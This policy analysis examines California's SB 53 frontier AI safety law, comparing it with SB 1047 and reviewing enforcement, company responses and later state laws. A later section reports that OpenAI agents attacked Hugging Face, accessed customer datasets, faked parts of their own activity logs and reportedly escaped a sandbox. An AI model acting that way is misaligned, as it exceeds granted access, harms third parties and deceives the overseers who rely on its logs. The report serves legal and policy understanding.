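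SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The law requires a company to describe how it approaches each of the ten topics, but it does not require any particular approach. Two weeks of outside testing, for example, becomes a legal duty only for a company that promises it in its framework.

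Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large developer is liable if it fails to follow its own framework, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. A company has a defence if its false statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the law has no similar defence for failing to follow the framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

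### The two bills side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | The developer writes its protocol, but the law also requires reasonable care | The developer |
| Whether a court judges the plan's quality | Yes | No. A court can ask whether the framework covers the ten topics and whether the company followed it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
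| Largest penalty on a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

The first two rows matter most for codification. Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented developers whose models criminals used to attack a power grid, would fare differently under SB 53 than under SB 1047. Alder, which followed a weak plan exactly, would probably have lost under SB 1047, but the state would have no case against it under SB 53 unless its framework skipped a required topic. The state would also have no case against Cedar, which matched its lax competitors. It would have one against Birch, which promised six weeks of testing and stopped after two. Victims could still sue all three for negligence, since SB 53 doesn't change existing remedies.

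SB 1047's duty of care remains only in SB 53's findings, where the Legislature observed that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", and SB 53's penalty clause does not enforce this finding.

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to develop. The final text of SB 53 does not require them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

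SB 53's penalties appear far weaker than SB 1047's, and in the case of a disaster they are. A developer with a $1 billion model would have risked $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047. Under SB 53 it risks at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" category. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reported that the fine for a first violation had dropped from $10 million.

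SB 53 is stricter, however, when a breach hurts nobody. Under SB 1047, a developer that never published its plan would have faced an order to publish it but no penalty. Under SB 53, it owes up to $1 million straight away. If the company in the earlier example, which saves $1 million by skipping a safeguard, has a one in five chance of the maximum penalty, its expected cost is $200,000 under SB 53 and at most $10,000 under SB 1047. Neither sum would deter a company that cared only about money, though a court might count several violations, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them.

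The word "codify" describes SB 53 much better than it does SB 1047. SB 53 mainly requires companies to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, as they promised in Seoul, and adds a penalty for failing to do so. Most of the ten topics the framework must cover have a counterpart in the Seoul text, and the required report on each model resembles the White House pledge on public reporting more closely than anything in SB 1047 does.

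SB 53 still does not fully match the companies' joint pledges. It requires reports to an emergency agency on a fixed deadline and protects whistleblowers who work on these risks, neither of which was in any joint pledge. It also leaves out the most important promise made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high. A framework has to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, but it does not have to say that the company will ever decide against deployment.

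### How the companies reacted

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, before the Legislature's final vote. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it considered a flaw of SB 1047. It wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

SB 53 is close to the law Anthropic proposed in July 2024. The main difference is that Anthropic also wanted a poor safety plan to count against a company after a catastrophe, while SB 53 leaves that question to ordinary negligence law. Anthropic also saw room to improve SB 53. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

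OpenAI instead asked California to avoid duplicating two arrangements the company had already accepted. These were the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had just said it would sign, and its agreement to let a federal centre test its models for national security risks. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August that did not mention SB 53 by name. Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that no state could, because the work needs sensitive information and security expertise.

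The worry about duplication is reasonable, but OpenAI's proposed remedy was broad. California would treat a developer as compliant "when they sign onto" a parallel framework or enter into a safety agreement with a federal agency. Read literally, the proposal would have let a developer meet its legal duty by signing, whether or not it then did what it had agreed to.

In SB 53, the Legislature adopted a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and a developer may follow those instead. A developer that chooses the federal rules and then fails to meet them violates California law. SB 53's other requirements have no such alternative.

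Trade groups that had fought SB 1047 also objected to the lighter bill that followed. In July 2025 the Assembly committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and CalChamber and its allies as opposed unless the bill was amended. Some of the bill's defenders saw its limited scope as a strength. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes this argument, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

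### The first year

Outsiders can only partly check how well companies have complied. Frameworks and model reports are public, but incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027. In August 2026 the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Reason Foundation had worried that companies might file the quarterly summaries as a formality, even when nothing had changed.

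The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework called for safeguards at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

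OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

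Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any doubt before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Before 2026, OpenAI's explanation would have largely settled what the sentence in its framework meant. Under SB 53, a court can decide the meaning, but only if the Attorney General sues, and it need not accept the company's later clarification. Companies are therefore no longer the only judges of what their promises mean, even though the law lets them write every word.

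In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, Xinhua reported. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

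An earlier draft might have covered the attack. In the version the Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, loss of control counted if it caused damage to "rights in money or property", but the final text dropped those words.

The state's reading is also open to question. SB 53 has another category of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's monitoring. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems to fit. The law excludes deception only during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion more broadly, saying that it covered the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe,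 and the state could fairly say that a theft of test answers did not.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right that the bill would have required a report, because it covered critical failures of a model's controls even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that the incident had not demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. After the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called on lawmakers to strengthen SB 53.

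Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted on AI mostly under laws other than SB 53. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office was then investigating xAI over sexual images made without people's consent, which SB 53 does not cover. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions that his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

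The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's November complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53, although a breach of SB 53 could in principle support the unfair competition claim. His office accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies, but SB 53 makes those policies binding only if they also appear in the company's published framework. SB 53 also provides for injunctions only in its whistleblower rules, so the state must rely on older laws to seek changes to OpenAI's testing.

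### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to word their safety frameworks vaguely, because specific promises are easier to enforce. Suppose one company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for six weeks, while a competitor promises only "appropriate testing". If both cut their tests to two weeks, the state would have a strong case against the first company and almost none against the second.

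The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that nothing in the law prevents a large company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that regrets a promise can drop it by publishing a new version of its framework. Because SB 53 binds a company only to that framework, a company could also put its stronger promises in a separate voluntary policy and publish a modest framework for the state.

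Leaving promises unenforced creates a different problem. A company that tests for six weeks loses time to one that doesn't, and a company that promised little can't be accused of breaking its word. Anthropic made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without a law labs might face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. SB 53 makes saying nothing less advantageous, since every large developer has to publish something on all ten topics and anyone can compare the results. Companies can still gain an advantage by doing less, however. SB 1047 would have reduced that advantage at least in part, because a court could have held a weak plan against the company that wrote it.

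Several companies have weakened their safety promises, but the evidence so far does not show that SB 53 caused this. The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, KQED reported in July 2026. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in February, less than two months after the law took effect. Its new policy calls some safety goals public targets rather than "hard commitments", which is wording a cautious lawyer would recommend.

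But the timing is weak evidence that SB 53 caused companies to loosen their policies. Anthropic did not cite the risk of a fine as a reason for its 2026 rewrite, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had also loosened parts of their policies in the spring of 2025, months before Newsom signed the law. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite added duties that a company worried mainly about enforcement would have avoided, and Google DeepMind tightened its framework after the law took effect.

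The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is more direct evidence of how the incentive works. OpenAI faced a legal complaint because its framework tied particular safeguards to a particular risk level. Without that link, The Midas Project would have had nothing to cite. SB 53 does little to stop companies from weakening their commitments. Anthropic had supported the law as a guard against this, but when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the law was already in force and required only that the company publish and justify the change.

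Minimum standards set by someone other than the companies would weaken the incentive to write vague safety plans, since vague wording would no longer protect a company that took poor precautions. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a federal law to let agencies set such standards, drawn partly from practices the industry had already adopted. It also wanted independent checks, because without them California has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and its Attorney General's suspicions.

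### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act included such a floor when the state's legislature first passed it in 2025. It required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, much as SB 1047 would have. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that Governor Kathy Hochul might ask for amendments that would bring the Act closer to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes the laws that New York and Illinois eventually adopted as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53.

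The RAISE Act is binding and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. SB 1047 had set the same deadline, which SB 53 relaxed to 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California.

Illinois revived the outside audits proposed in SB 1047 when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not begin until 2028, two years after SB 1047's would have.

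Companies have meanwhile promised audits without waiting for Illinois to require them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. Under it, they are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is voluntary, and no statute punishes a company that misses the deadline.

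SB 53 could make the promised audit binding on any signatory that counts as a large frontier developer, but only if the developer writes the audit into its California framework. Skipping the audit would then be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.
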